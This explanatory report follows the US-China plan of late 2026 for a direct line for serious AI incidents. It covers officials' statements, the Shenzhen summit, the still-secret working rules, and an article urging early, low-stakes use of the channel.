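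By 10 November the US and China had agreed to set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to Bessent's remarks in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

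Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. No public report from the rest of November appears to show either government using the channel. At the start of December, the channel was still an agreed plan, and any working rules it had were secret.

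*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article published as the September summit ended, urges the two governments to develop "a habit of talking" before they need it. Officials could start with small incidents that embarrass nobody, such as an AI agent accessing a public website by mistake. If the first message sent through the channel claimed that a deleted model was stolen property and that nothing else was under attack, the officials receiving it would have no experience to help them judge whether to believe it.
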